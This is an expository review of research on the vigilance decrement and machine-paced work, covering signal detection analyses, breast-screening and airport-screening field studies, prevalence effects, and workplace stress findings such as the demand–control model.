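Thomson and colleagues tested their argument by asking participants to respond to the names of four-legged animals in a list of words. For one group, the other words were names of ordinary objects, which are easy to reject. For the other group, animals without four legs replaced some of the objects. These animals appeared as often as the targets and produced more false alarms. When the researchers calculated d′ from all the responses, it fell in both groups. When they used only the responses to the targets and the misleading animals, d′ stayed level, and the only change was that participants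 grew more cautious.

Fraulini and colleagues replied that the argument had theoretical, methodological and procedural faults. Klein and Feltmate agree with them that Thomson's team ignored much of the earlier research. Some of those older experiments don't have the problem with false alarms. Jane Mackworth's participants made many, and she found a fall in d′ even in a forced-choice version of the task, where observers had to pick the interval or place that contained the signal. Reluctance to report can't lower the score in such a test, because observers must always answer. Klein and Feltmate also note that Thomson's team limited its claim to "modern" tasks, which tend to be short and easy.

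Becoming more cautious may be reasonable. An observer who starts out expecting more targets than there are will report too many, then cut back as she learns the true rate. Klein and Feltmate cite Craig, who analyzed 30 published studies and found strong support for this explanation. If it is correct, part of the decline results from learning rather than a loss of attention.

A lapse, when the observer looks away or thinks about something else, causes a different kind of error. Jerison and Pickett raised this possibility in 1963, but d′ and the criterion can't reveal it. The screener from the first section had 80% hits and 10% false alarms, for a d′ of 2.12. Suppose she now pays no attention 15% of the time and otherwise performs as before. Her hits fall to 68% and her false alarms to 8.5%. The formula gives a d′ of 1.84 and a slightly stricter cut-off, so she appears to have become less able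 and more cautious.

McCarley and Yamani (2021) separated the three causes by varying the targets' strength from barely noticeable to obvious. They plotted how often people reported a target at each strength, early and late in the session. Lost sensitivity makes the curve less steep, because strong and weak targets become harder to tell apart. Caution shifts the whole curve, because people need a stronger target before they report it. Lapses lower the top of the curve, because someone who isn't looking misses even obvious targets. McCarley and Yamani found good evidence of all three.

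Román-Caballero and colleagues (2023) then applied the method to a large dataset in which an earlier analysis had found a highly significant loss of sensitivity. They no longer found evidence for that loss, but found evidence for lapses instead. Hemmerich and colleagues conclude that follow-up studies have confirmed only caution and lapses as reliable parts of the decline.

Better tasks could help settle the question. *Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025) proposes one in which people watch a stream of images, most shown for 800 milliseconds, and report any shown for 1,120. Performance drops within three minutes, so researchers could repeat the test many times in one session. False alarms are still rare in this task. Skinner and Giesbrecht suggested changing the instructions or rewards to produce more, but nobody had yet reported doing so.

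For now, the evidence is strongest for growing caution, which appears at both slow and fast rates. Lapses probably account for much of what researchers used to call lost sensitivity. Sensitivity likely does decline in some fast tasks, given Parasuraman's confidence ratings and the forced-choice results. The average size of that decline is uncertain because many of the 138 conditions may have the fault that Thomson and colleagues described.

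Lapses also do more harm when a machine sets the pace. If a screener's mind wanders for five seconds while a bag waits for her to press a key, she loses only those five seconds. If the machine moves to a new bag every ten seconds, the same lapse still leaves her at least five seconds for each bag. If it moves every two seconds, she misses one or two bags completely and has less time to look at others.

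### Four explanations and what they predict about pace

Psychologists have proposed many reasons for the decline. Four of them lead to different expectations about what happens when the pace rises or the observer controls it. Their authors were mainly trying to explain the effect of time, so the predictions in this table are inferences from the theories:

| Explanation | If the pace rises | If the observer controls the pace |
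|---|---|---|
| Effort uses up a limited mental capacity | Steeper decline, with more judgments and less rest | Less decline if she slows down or rests |
| Monotony leads to mind-wandering | Unclear, with fewer gaps but more repetition | Less decline if choosing keeps her involved |
| Control over attention weakens | Mixed, since short gaps are easier to bridge but fast items need more attention | Less harm, because items wait during a lapse |
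| Other activities become more attractive | Steeper decline if she has no time for anything else | Less decline if she can pause for something else |

According to the depleted-capacity view, monitoring is hard work that uses up observers' capacity faster than they can restore it. Grier (2003) cites studies in which people reported more fatigue, restlessness, sleepiness and headaches after a watch, and considers this consistent with prolonged effort draining capacity. Harder tasks often produce steeper declines, and sleep loss makes the decline worse. The harm done by fast or irregular events also fits this view, since both give observers less chance to rest.

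Exhaustion does not easily explain why a telephone call restored performance in Mackworth's experiment, because a short conversation seems unlikely to restore a capacity that half an hour of work had used up. Some complicated tasks also produce less decline than simple ones. The National Academies chapter describes experiments in which people watched between 6 and 36 sources for several hours with little or no decline, though they missed many signals throughout. Later work found that extra mental demands reduced the decline only up to a fairly low level of demand, beyond which the decline returned.

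The word "capacity" is also vague. Hemmerich and colleagues discuss a proposal that it is the glucose available to active brain cells, backed by a reserve that the brain draws on when a task seems worth the effort. This could explain why rewards improve performance only briefly, but researchers have yet to show that changes in this fuel cause the decline in attention.

The **mind-wandering** explanation is that a task with little to do is boring and leaves attention free to drift. *Examining the association between vigilance and mind wandering* (Schwartzman, Zanesco and colleagues, 2025) asked 310 students to watch a series of digits for ten minutes and press a key for every digit except 3. Fifteen times during the task, the students rated how far their attention had strayed, from 1 (completely on the task) to 5 (completely off it).

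The average rating rose from about 1.4 to 1.8, while accuracy fell by about 7%. Students whose attention drifted more as the task went on tended to lose more accuracy (the correlation between the two changes was −0.48). This fairly strong link doesn't show which came first, since people who notice their mistakes may also lose interest. The average student also remained much nearer to "on the task" than off it. The task differs from searching for rare faults because people press the key for almost every digit and have to stop themselves from pressing it for a 3. Skinner and Giesbrecht note that performance on such tasks depends partly on the ability to hold back a response.

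**Weakening control.** Thomson, Besner and Smilek combined the first two ideas in 2015. They proposed that people's mental capacity stays constant, but their minds wander by default and they become less able to keep their attention on the task. More of their capacity then goes to unrelated thoughts. Performance should decline more on fast or difficult tasks, because they need a larger share of that capacity.

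A fast, regular pace may help some people stay attentive when they would drift during a long wait. In four experiments reported in *Working Memory Capacity and Sustained Attention*, Unsworth and Robison compared people with more and less working memory, the ability to hold and use information over a few seconds. Those with less had slower responses at their worst moments when the gap between events was long or unpredictable, but working memory made no difference when the gap was short and fixed. The slowest pace may therefore not always be best. An experiment cited by Hemmerich and colleagues also suggests this, because performance declined in tasks with low and high mental loads but not in one with a medium load. Later work has not always repeated the result.

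**Forgone activities.** An observer may also unconsciously weigh the value of continuing against that of doing something else. As the watch goes on, the alternatives become more attractive and she puts in less effort. This would explain why, in the student experiment, those who reported more motivation had a smaller increase in mind-wandering. But their accuracy did not decline measurably less, and people who find a task easy may report more motivation afterwards.

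An older theory, proposed by Jane Mackworth, makes the most direct prediction about pace. She suggested that the brain responds less and less to a repeated stimulus, a process called habituation, so more frequent events should make the response fade sooner. In support of a similar idea, Michael Posner published a graph in 1975 that plotted people's detections and the brain's electrical responses against the gap between stimuli. Klein and Feltmate point out that the two sets of data came from different experiments, one with visual and one with auditory stimuli, which the graph did not indicate. Jumping spiders also respond less over time, in a pattern like the human one, and caffeine reduces the effect, so at least part of the decline may not require boredom or daydreaming.

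Klein and Feltmate think several of these causes operate together, in proportions that depend on the task. The event-rate experiments can't separate these causes, because a faster pace changes the number of judgments, the time for rest and the amount of repetition at once. An experiment on control, however, can keep the pace the same for everyone.

### When observers set their own pace

Few researchers have directly compared self-paced and externally paced monitoring. Mohney's master's thesis, *Age and vigilance* (1986), used a design that separates the effect of controlling the pace from the effect of the pace itself. Mohney tested 48 people aged 18 to 76, in pairs, for an hour. Each person watched a row of three lights. Usually two flashed, and participants had to press a key when all three did. One member of each pair controlled how fast the flashes came, and the other saw them at the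 same rate. Neither knew that one person was setting the pace for both.

The people who controlled the pace missed far fewer targets and raised far fewer false alarms. They either were better at telling targets from harmless flashes or had fewer lapses in which they pressed by mistake or failed to press when they should have. Greater caution or readiness to respond can't explain the difference, because either would have reduced one kind of error and increased the other. Speed can't explain it either, because both members of a pair worked at the same rate.

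If the decline depended only on the number of judgments, it would be the same for both. The most likely reason for the difference is timing. Someone who feels her attention slipping can slow the flashes at that moment, but her partner gets her changes of pace whether or not they suit him. Older participants chose slower rates, but the advantage of self-pacing grew more over the hour for younger people, so it isn't simply a way for slower observers to keep up.

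The evidence is limited because only 24 people set the pace, the task was very simple, and a master's thesis doesn't go through the same review as a journal article. The study also doesn't show whether the benefit came from the adjustments or from feeling in charge. An experimenter could test this by giving some observers a control that has no effect.

Scerbo, Greenwald and Sawin published another comparison in 1993, which also measured how demanding people found the work. In a review with 230 references, Hemmerich and colleagues cite only this experiment as evidence that control over the pace can improve performance, so there seems to be little evidence on this point compared with the large literature on event rate.

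Peter Hancock argues, more radically, that the decline is largely a product of the experiments, because researchers force people to watch something they wouldn't choose to watch and decide when and for how long they watch it. If he is right, self-pacing should help only partly, since the people who set their own pace in Mohney's study still had to stay for the full hour. Hemmerich and colleagues reply that similar declines appear outside the classic laboratory tasks, including in studies of drivers who supervise automated cars. This is evidence that the decline is real, but those drivers don't choose when a hazard appears either, so it doesn't show that the decline would persist if people controlled the pace.

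## Whether the decline appears in working screeners

In England, two readers separately examine each woman's mammograms, the X-ray images that can reveal breast cancer. They work through the cases in batches, normally in the same order. If attention fades during a batch, both readers are least attentive for the same women. If one reader works in reverse order, the women whom the other reader reaches last are seen by someone who is still fresh.

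Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016) tested this idea in a randomised trial called CO-OPS, reported in *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*. The trial covered 1,194,147 women at 46 of England's 80 breast screening centres, in 37,688 batches with a median of 35 women each. The 360 readers were all qualified and doing their ordinary work. Each time someone opened a batch, the software chose at random whether its two readers would see it in the same order or in opposite orders. For some of the same-order batches, both readers read in reverse order, so they couldn't tell which group a batch belonged to.

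| | Same order | Opposite orders | Difference in percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women with a cancer detected | 0.87% | 0.88% | 0.01 (−0.02 to 0.04) |
| Women recalled for further tests | 4.17% | 4.14% | −0.03 (−0.10 to 0.04) |
| Women the readers disagreed about | 3.48% | 3.43% | −0.05 (−0.11 to 0.02) |

Earlier records suggested that changing the order might help readers find one more cancer for every 2,000 women, or 0.05 percentage points. The confidence interval's upper limit is 0.04 points, so a benefit that large is unlikely. Readers didn't follow the plan for 13% of the women in the opposite-order group, which would slightly weaken any effect. At most centres the second reader could see the first reader's decision, but the result was the same at the 16 centres where it was hidden.

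Changing the order might not help even if readers did get worse, for example because the two readers tend to overlook different signs. The researchers therefore examined how first readers' decisions changed within a batch. Their odds of detecting a cancer were almost the same at the 40th case as at the first (odds ratio 0.987, confidence interval 0.929 to 1.048), but they recalled 4.6% of women at the 40th case, compared with 6.4% at the first. Growing caution is the best-supported part of the decline in laboratory experiments. These readers also grew more cautious, but they missed few, if any, additional cancers within a single batch.

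### Up to 200 women without a break

A batch takes only 20 to 30 minutes, which may be too short for a decline to appear, but many readers examined several batches in succession. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024) joined these batches into sessions when they reanalysed the trial's data in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*. They treated a session as finished when the reader had recorded no decision for 20 minutes. They analysed sessions of up to 200 women, which take two hours at the median speed of 36 seconds a case. By then they could also count cancers that screening had missed and that caused symptoms within three years.

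Between the start of a session and the 200th woman, the share of women recalled fell from 4.66% to 3.24%, and readers' average time per case fell from 74 seconds to 55. The same thing happened when readers went through a batch in reverse order, so differences between the women don't explain it.

The paper reports no significant decline in detection, but its estimate is consistent with one. For every five additional women, the odds of detecting a cancer were multiplied by 0.998, with a confidence interval of 0.994 to 1.0008. Compounded, that is a fall in the odds of about 4% over 100 women and about 8% over 200. The interval for 200 women runs from a fall of about a fifth to a rise of 3%.

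A Norwegian study that the paper describes did find a significant decline among 148 radiologists who read mammograms from 610,104 women. Over the first 100 cases of a session, cancer detections fell by 0.2 per 1,000 women, or 5%, and false alarms fell by 10 per 1,000. The English estimate of about 4% is close to this 5%, so the two results differ less than the studies' conclusions suggest. Neither study can completely rule out other causes. For instance, the Norwegian radiologists may have put difficult cases aside for later.

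In Norway, radiologists raised 50 fewer false alarms for each cancer they no longer detected. Readers who become more cautious miss few additional cancers because they start out recalling women readily. In the English trial, only about one in five recalled women had cancer, so the first women a reader stops recalling tend to be those with the faintest signs. The readers seem to have become more cautious, with no clear gain in their ability to recognise cancer. Their criterion became stricter, but d′ didn't improve to match the gain in accuracy that Taylor-Phillips and colleagues describe.

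Breaks partly reversed this. At the start of a session, readers recalled about 5% of women after at least eight hours away, and 4.7% when the analysis also included sessions after shorter breaks. *Fatigue and performance in interpreting breast screening mammograms* (Taylor-Phillips, Clarke and colleagues, 2012), an earlier study of seven readers at one centre, similarly found a higher recall rate in the first ten cases after a break of over an hour than in the next ten.

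The 2024 paper recommends letting readers examine several batches of up to 200 women in a row if they wish. This choice matters because the readers in the study also decided when to stop. A reader who felt her attention slipping after 80 cases could stop, and the figures for the 200th case would not include her. The researchers found the same changes in recall and speed in sessions of every length, but this doesn't show how well readers would detect cancers if a manager made them continue.

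### Airport screeners at busy times

At European airports, a regulation normally limits screeners to 20 minutes of reviewing images, followed by at least ten minutes without any, according to CASRA (2018), a Swiss centre for research on airport security. *Time on task and task load in visual inspection* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2023) cites an airport security expert who says the limit probably comes from laboratory experiments on vigilance. Airports would like longer sessions because they are moving screeners to separate rooms, and walking to and from the checkpoint takes time.

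Real bombs are too rare to show whether a screener's detection changes during a session, so airports use a system called threat image projection. It inserts pictures of guns, knives and explosives into about 1 to 4% of bag images and records whether the screener reports them. *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* (Buser, 2023) cites research in which about a third of the pictures looked unrealistic, so screeners may recognise some of them by their flaws.

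Meuter and Lacherez (2016) used these records to study sessions of up to 30 minutes. As Buser and colleagues describe the results, detection was stable when screeners saw relatively few bags. When they analysed more than 5.4 bags a minute, detection fell from 94% to 92% after 20 minutes and to 87% after 30, so the share of missed threats more than doubled. This decline appeared at less than a quarter of the dividing line of 24 events a minute that Parasuraman and Davies had proposed. Their figure came from simple signals such as flashes, whereas a screener has to search a whole bag. The airport didn't record false alarms, so the screeners may have become worse at seeing threats or less willing to report them.

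Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2020), in *Why stop after 20 minutes?*, measured both kinds of error in a simulation where 71 professional screeners inspected bags for an hour. About half took a ten-minute break after every 20 minutes, as the European rule requires, and the others worked straight through. Detection didn't decline in either group, and breaks made no difference to it, although the screeners without breaks reported more distress. The test set no fixed time for each bag. In *Work design for airport security officers*, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2019) gave 72 students either fixed breaks or breaks whenever they liked, and both groups performed about the same.

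The screeners in the simulation knew that no aircraft depended on them, so Buser and colleagues ran a four-month study at an international airport. There, 22 screeners worked for up to 60 minutes at a time and 19 worked for about 20 minutes. They sat in a room near the checkpoint and had at most 20 seconds for each bag. The longer sessions lasted 35 minutes on average, because screeners could stop early and other duties often interrupted them. The two groups detected almost the same share of fake threats, 85.5% with longer sessions and 85.7% with shorter ones.

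In the longer sessions, the effect of time on detection depended on how many bags the screener saw per minute. The next table gives approximate detection rates from the paper's statistical model for a typical screener around midday. "Early" and "late" are one standard deviation before and after the average point in a session, and "few" and "many" are one standard deviation below and above the average number of bags per minute.

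| Bags per minute | Early in the session | Late in the session |
|---|---|---|
| Few | 87% | 88% |
| Average | 87% | 85% |
| Many | 87% | 81% |

A high rate made no difference early on but did later. Only 15% of images came at a rate the study classed as high, which helps explain why the groups' overall results were so similar. Screeners also decided faster and sent fewer bags for a manual search as a session went on.

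The pace may not have caused all of the fall in detection. The number of bags per minute depends on how quickly the screener decides as well as on the passengers, so a screener who starts to hurry will both raise her own rate and miss more. Differences between screeners explained 5.5 times as much of the variation in detection as time, pace, date and hour of day combined. In a later survey, 15 of the screeners said that, on average, work became difficult after about 39 minutes and the best length was 32 minutes.

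### When targets are rare

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even if they have just started work. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. In a 2007 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers missed about 20% of weapons when half the bags contained one, and more than 40% when 2% of bags did. Newly trained US airport officers later showed the same effect.

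According to signal detection theory, this happens because a screener has good reason to require more evidence when nearly every bag is harmless. The screener from the first section had a d′ of 2.12. If half the bags are dangerous, she makes the fewest mistakes by setting her cut-off at 1.06 standard deviations above the average harmless bag, and she finds 86% of the prohibited items. If 2% are dangerous, her best cut-off is 2.90, and she finds only 22%. This calculation treats a missed bomb and a needless search as equally bad, so a sensible screener would set her cut-off well below 2.90.

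The prevalence effect can look like a decline over time, because people need experience to learn how rare the targets are. Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger could separate the prevalence effect from the effect of time because each screener took the test twice, once with a prohibited item in half the bags and once with an item in one bag in eight. Buser reports that screeners grew more cautious over the first 40 minutes when targets were rare and less cautious when targets were common. Time alone should have pushed them in the same direction in both tests. The researchers had told the screeners how common the targets would be, but they still didn't adjust at once.

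Rarity also affects how researchers should measure sensitivity. In this experiment, d′ was higher when targets were rare, more likely because of the formula used to calculate it than because screeners had become better at telling bags apart. The usual formula is correct only if the evidence from dangerous bags varies as much as the evidence from harmless ones, and the screeners' results suggested that it varied about one and a half times as much. Suppose the average dangerous bag is 2.5 on the same scale and a screener raises her cut-off from 1 to 2. Her hits fall from 84% to 63% and her false alarms from 16% to 2%. Under the usual formula, her d′ rises from about 2.0 to 2.3, although her ability hasn't changed.

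This matters for the breast screening results, which rely on the same formula. If mammograms with cancer also vary more than those without, the readers' growing caution should have raised their d′. So their d′ could have stayed steady even if they became slightly worse at recognising cancer.

Long watches make it harder to separate the effect of rare threats from boredom. Carnegie Mellon University's *"Inattentional Blindness," Not Incompetence, Could Explain Many Failures To Detect Threats* describes a video surveillance simulation in which people missed about 45% of threats when two appeared in two hours and 25% when 25 appeared. The people who saw more threats also had more practice at recognising them, so rarity may not account for the whole difference.

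### How filtering software changes what remains

Software that removes easy items changes both how common the targets are and how hard they are to find. Suppose 20 of 1,000 bags contain a threat, and 15 of those threats are obvious. The table shows what a perfect filter would leave for the screener:

| What the software does | Bags left | Threats left | Share with a threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,000 | 20 | 2% |
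| Clears 800 plainly harmless bags | 200 | 20 | 10% |
| Sends the 15 obvious threats straight to a manual search | 985 | 5 | 0.5% |
| Both | 185 | 5 | 2.7% |

When software clears harmless bags, threats become more common among the rest, which should make the screener readier to report them. Removing the obvious threats makes threats rarer, which should make her less ready to report them, and leaves the ones that are hardest to see. Automated tests that catch simple programming errors before human review would affect a code reviewer in the same way. If the software does both, threats are about as common as before, but nearly every bag left is difficult. The screener's detection rate will probably fall even if she is as attentive as ever. These bags also take longer to inspect, so a quota set before the change now gives her too little time.

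A very effective filter could leave a queue in which almost everything is a target. In *The Limits of Visual Inspection*, Schneier quotes research in which people searching simulated baggage raised more false alarms when 98% of the bags contained a target. Screeners in the 2020 experiment adjusted to a new mix only after experiencing it, so reviewers may be too reluctant or too ready to object for a while after a filter changes.

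### Why the decline at work is small

Short sessions can't explain the results from breast screening, because half of the laboratory decline usually appears within 15 minutes and some readers continued for two hours or more. Problems may still emerge over a whole day. The review *Fatigue in radiology* describes ten trainee radiologists who worked for more than ten hours straight. The rate of major discrepancies in their reports was 2% in the last two hours and 1% earlier. A study of 2.9 million examinations also found more major discrepancies late in shifts. Neither result isolates the effect of attention, because the cases and the help available from colleagues may also change during the day.

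The rarity of cancer is a better explanation for the lack of a clear decline. Even data from a million women produced an estimate too imprecise to rule out a fall of several per cent, and most workplaces have far less data. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues counted 608 studies of the vigilance decrement in a medical database, but only four examined real work. Meuter and Lacherez's study would be a fifth. Two of the four concerned radar. The wartime report found that operators missed more after 30 to 45 minutes, while the other study found no decline among 16 operators watching simulated aircraft mixed into live traffic.

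Experience may help. English breast readers must examine at least 5,000 cases a year, and Taylor-Phillips and colleagues cite a study in which experienced closed-circuit television operators were less prone to decline. But the wartime radar operators were also well trained. Selection probably also plays a part, because people who can't concentrate on repetitive images may leave such jobs or never get them. None of these studies followed the people who left, so they can't show how much selection matters.

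Control over the pace and natural pauses are better supported explanations. A mammogram remains available if the reader's attention lapses, whereas a radar blip disappears whether or not anyone has seen it. In the airport study, screeners with longer sessions saw roughly seven bags a minute and spent about 3.6 seconds deciding on each, which left more than half of every minute free. Detection fell over time only when bags came faster and the pauses shrank. This is consistent with pauses protecting attention, but screeners were not randomly assigned to busy or quiet periods.

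A pull request, like a mammogram, stays available until the reviewer gets to it. Someone who watches an AI agent and must stop it before it does damage is closer to the radar operator.

### Whether the laboratory creates the decline

*In Search of Vigilance* (Hancock, 2013) takes the argument about control further and attributes the decline largely to forced monitoring. Hancock would describe the decline as growing inattention rather than weakening capacity. The breast screening results fit this view well, since experts who chose their own pace and breaks showed little or no loss of detection over two hours.

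Klein and Feltmate treat the decline as real, as do Hemmerich and colleagues, who pointed to drivers of automated cars. Klein and Feltmate consider it common and think preventing it is important in radiology, air traffic control and road safety. History partly supports them, because the Royal Air Force noticed the problem on patrol before Mackworth built his clock to reproduce it in the laboratory. Hancock could answer that the patrols, like the laboratory test, were enforced monitoring.

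The field studies support a position between the two. Breast readers became more cautious even though they controlled their own pace, so that part of the laboratory pattern doesn't require a fixed pace. But at the airport, where screeners could also end a session early, detection fell clearly only when the bags came quickly. A mostly harmless change in caution therefore seems to lead to missed targets when the pace is fast, though the evidence is observational, from two airports, and this still needs a randomised test.

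## Fatigue and stress under an imposed pace

A pace can strain people without making them miss more. The professional screeners who inspected simulated bags for an hour without a break found as many prohibited items as colleagues who took breaks, but they reported more distress. Researchers find it harder to tell how much of such strain comes from the pace itself, because a faster machine usually brings more work, and more work tires people whoever decides the timing. To separate the two, they have to compare people who do the same amount of the same work, some with control over the timing and some without. Few studies have done this, and their results don't all agree.

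### Output, errors and preferences

Burke and Salvendy reviewed 85 studies of machine-paced and self-paced work in 1981. According to the ILO Encyclopaedia, 48% were laboratory studies, 30% took place in industry and 4% combined the two. The rest were conceptual papers or reviews, so about 70 contributed original data. Of the 103 variables in these studies, 41% were physiological, 32% concerned performance and 27% were psychological.

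This review recommends leaving tasks with a high mental or perceptual load self-paced. It also concludes that people who work at top speed for a long time become overstrained, and that too slow a speed can harm performance. A review of this kind gives employers practical guidance, but it doesn't show how much strain an imposed pace adds to a given job.

Many workers don't mind a machine setting the pace. Salvendy followed industrial workers for a year and found that 45% preferred self-paced work, 45% preferred machine-paced work and 10% disliked work of any type. Those who preferred machine pacing tended to be more practical and more dependent on a group, while those who preferred self-pacing tended to be more imaginative and self-sufficient. These preferences don't show whether machine pacing harms workers, because people can prefer a job that strains them.

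The evidence on performance is more uniform. Hurrell and Colligan reviewed comparisons in jobs such as testing electrical parts, grading timber and sorting mail. People consistently produced less, made more errors or did both when a machine set the pace.

Much of this loss probably comes from fixed time windows that cut off the longest jobs. In Conrad's studies, paced workers could match the output of unpaced workers when each item stayed available for a relatively long time. When the time was shorter, items sometimes arrived before the worker was ready, and at other times the worker had to wait for the next one. Dudley timed experienced workers and found that they took much longer than usual on a few items when they set their own pace. Under machine pacing, these long cycles largely disappeared. Some items presumably still needed the extra time, so workers must have hurried them or let them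 pass.

The best pace also varies between people. Brown found that men in their forties and fifties couldn't easily keep up a pace set for men in their twenties on a grid-matching task. In a paced inspection task, people who generally believe they control what happens to them performed worse than people who attribute events to outside forces.

### Two experiments that separate speed from control

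The best way to find out whether speed or lack of control does the harm is to vary them separately. *Work preferences as moderators of the effects of paced and unpaced work* (1990) describes a laboratory simulation of mechanised letter sorting that came close to this. The same people worked at a fast machine pace, a slow machine pace and a pace they chose themselves. Before and after each condition, they took tests of mental performance and rated their stress and arousal.

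People sorted letters at least as well when they set their own pace as when a machine set it. Participants also said how demanding their ideal job would be and how much discretion it would give them. The amount of discretion they wanted influenced how machine pacing, compared with self-pacing, affected their stress and test results. The level of demand they wanted influenced how a fast pace, compared with a slow one, affected their arousal. Speed and control therefore seem to affect people in different ways, so slowing the machine down may not relieve the stress of being unable to control it.

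An experiment by Manenica (1977), which Hurrell and Colligan cite, is the hardest result to reconcile with the idea that an imposed pace is always harder. Trained people did a simple assembly task for two hours at their own pace and for two hours at a machine's pace, which the experimenter set to each person's own average. Speed and quantity were therefore the same, and only control over the timing differed. Recordings of breathing and heartbeat indicated that the self-paced work put the higher load on them.

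One possible explanation is that a person who paces herself must also decide when to start each item, watch her speed and push herself to keep going, whereas a machine takes over those tasks. The recordings fit this idea, because people's bodies seemed to prepare for self-paced work but react slightly late to machine-paced work.

The result may not carry over to reviewing. A trained assembler takes about the same time for every unit, so a machine that runs at her average speed rarely delivers a unit before she is ready, but a reviewer's times vary far more. The experiment also measured the body's response over a few hours, so it couldn't detect anxiety or dissatisfaction that builds up over months.

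### Sawmills, post offices and poultry lines

Studies of real jobs cover longer periods but give up this control. The best known is of a Swedish sawmill just south of the Arctic Circle. Johansson, who coordinated the study, recalls in *Workplace stress* that her team collected data there in 1974. Scandinavian trade unions were then criticising conditions in mechanised industry, and reformers wanted better evidence.

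Her colleagues Frankenhaeuser and Gardell compared 14 workers in paced jobs with ten in maintenance and other less restricted work. They tested the workers' urine for adrenaline and noradrenaline, hormones the body releases when a person is aroused. The paced workers excreted more noradrenaline, and workers with shorter job cycles excreted more adrenaline. The paced group also felt more irritated and had more psychosomatic, cardiovascular and nervous disorders.

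Hurrell and Colligan also list a 1978 paper by Johansson and two colleagues, which found that paced sawmill workers had higher levels of both hormones. The two reports probably describe the same sawmill, so they shouldn't count as independent confirmation. With only 24 workers, a few unusual people could have shifted the averages a lot. Maintenance workers also walk around, talk to people and solve varied problems, so their lower hormone levels may have little to do with who sets their pace.

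The US government report *Job demands and worker health in machine-paced mail sorting operations* (1985) describes a much larger study, based on questionnaires sent to about 12,300 postal employees at 48 locations. Operators of paced letter-sorting machines reported a higher workload, more pressure and greater demands on concentration and memory than colleagues in unpaced jobs. They were also less satisfied and had more headaches, eye strain and pain in the neck, arms and hands.

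About 48% of the machine operators sent back usable answers, compared with about 62% of the others. The survey would exaggerate the difference between the groups if operators with complaints were more likely to reply, or understate it if the most exhausted operators were less likely to. The researchers thought that lighting, seating and other features of the workstation might explain the visual and muscular problems, in which case slowing the machine would do little to help. They recommended an ergonomic inspection.

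Hurrell compared over two thousand postal machine operators with colleagues in unpaced jobs. Both men and women in the paced jobs scored significantly worse on all six mood measures. This suggests that the strain goes beyond sore eyes and arms, although the two groups also did different jobs.

Bodily measures don't always match what workers report. *Comparison of biochemical and survey results of a four year study* (1981) describes 52 postal employees who were new to the letter-sorting machine. Those with more years on it were more bored, less satisfied, more hostile and more depressed, but their blood and urine showed no corresponding trend. Hurrell and Colligan report a similar inconsistency in other studies. Paced people had faster heartbeats than self-paced people in studies of inspection, sorting and reaction time, but not in a study where they marked and stapled papers.

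Poultry inspectors are the closest of these groups to modern reviewers, because their job is to make judgments. *Stress/strain and linespeed in paced work* (1981) analysed answers from 418 US government inspectors who examined carcasses on moving lines. The lines usually ran at 15 to 23 birds a minute, which left 2.6 to 4 seconds per bird. Each inspector reported the speed of her line and the speed she would have preferred, and the researchers calculated the difference.

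The gap between actual and preferred speed was related to all nine measures of strain in the study. Six of them, including anxiety, depression, anger and boredom, were lowest when the two speeds roughly matched. Fatigue was also related to the gap, but it wasn't among those six. A line can therefore be uncomfortably slow as well as uncomfortably fast, and two inspectors may need different speeds.

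The researchers concluded that machine-paced work "definitely causes increased strain", which goes beyond their evidence. Every inspector worked on a paced line, so there was no self-paced group for comparison. The survey also can't show whether the strain came before the wish for a slower line, as it might for an inspector who is anxious about something at home.

### What else comes with a paced job

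Paced jobs are often faster, duller and worse paid than the unpaced jobs researchers compare them with. Hurrell and Colligan complain that field studies mostly failed to allow for pay, age, shift work, length of employment and social class. Any of these could produce a difference in stress even if pacing had no effect.

Suppose a factory's paced assemblers are more anxious than its mechanics. The assemblers may also earn less, work nights and repeat one movement thousands of times a day, so the comparison doesn't show how much the pacing contributes to their anxiety. If the factory let them control the belt and changed nothing else, their anxiety might fall a lot or hardly at all.

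Staff turnover can cause the opposite error, making a study underestimate the harm. A survey of 95 large manufacturers found the highest turnover among paced employees, and older workers tend to move out of such jobs. If the people who suffer most leave, those who stay to answer the questionnaire are unusually tolerant of paced work.

Broadbent and Gath interviewed workers at a British car plant where medical records showed a great deal of anxiety on the assembly line. They separated the effects of pacing from those of repetition, which most studies don't do. Workers with repetitive jobs were less satisfied but no more anxious, while workers with paced jobs were more anxious but no less satisfied. The length of the work cycle made no difference to satisfaction or anxiety. This is good evidence that dullness doesn't explain all the effects of paced work, and it also suggests that an employer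 who measures only job satisfaction could overlook the effect of pacing.

In a paper products factory, paced workers were absent more often even after researchers accounted for wages. A study of attendance records also found more absence among 700 paced telegraphists than among 800 self-paced workers. Absence is a useful measure because it doesn't depend on how people describe their feelings, though people miss work for many reasons besides stress.

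Hurrell and Colligan concluded in 1987 that the size of pacing's effect depends on the situation and the person, and that researchers knew very little about how the two interact. They still thought employers should choose self-paced work where they could, because the effects of pacing were seldom positive. That rule is sensible when self-pacing costs little, but less useful to a manager who has to decide how much to spend on it.

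### Workload and control in the demand–control model

In the 1970s, Robert Karasek developed the demand–control model, which separates the amount of work from the lack of control over it. Demands include how much work a person has and how fast she must do it. Control here means how far she can decide when and how to do it. Karasek predicted the most strain in jobs that combine high demands with low control. High control should also help people learn, partly because they see the results of their own decisions.

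By this model, a luggage screener on a fast belt has high demands and low control. A programmer with forty pull requests waiting has high demands too, but she can choose which request to open and how long to read it. Her position is better than the screener's, but how much better depends on how the two factors combine. Control might simply lower strain by the same amount whatever the workload, or it might protect people specifically from heavy demands. The following scores, invented for illustration, show the difference:

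| | Low demands | High demands, if the effects simply add up | High demands, if control protects |
|---|---|---|---|
| High control | 10 | 20 | 12 |
| Low control | 20 | 30 | 30 |

If the effects of load and control add up, an overloaded worker who gains control sees her strain fall from 30 to 20, still twice that of someone with control and a light load. If control protects against the effects of a heavy load, her strain falls to 12, and the load hardly matters any more. An organisation that gives its reviewers freedom over their schedules while doubling their work is in effect assuming that control will protect them, as in the last column.

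A long-term study by Harvey and colleagues, reported in Psychiatric News (2018), supports the view that demands and control both matter. After allowing for earlier psychiatric problems and other factors, workers with high demands had 1.70 times the odds of developing symptoms of depression or anxiety by age 50, and workers with low control had 1.89 times the odds. Workers with job strain, the combination of the two, had 2.22 times the odds.

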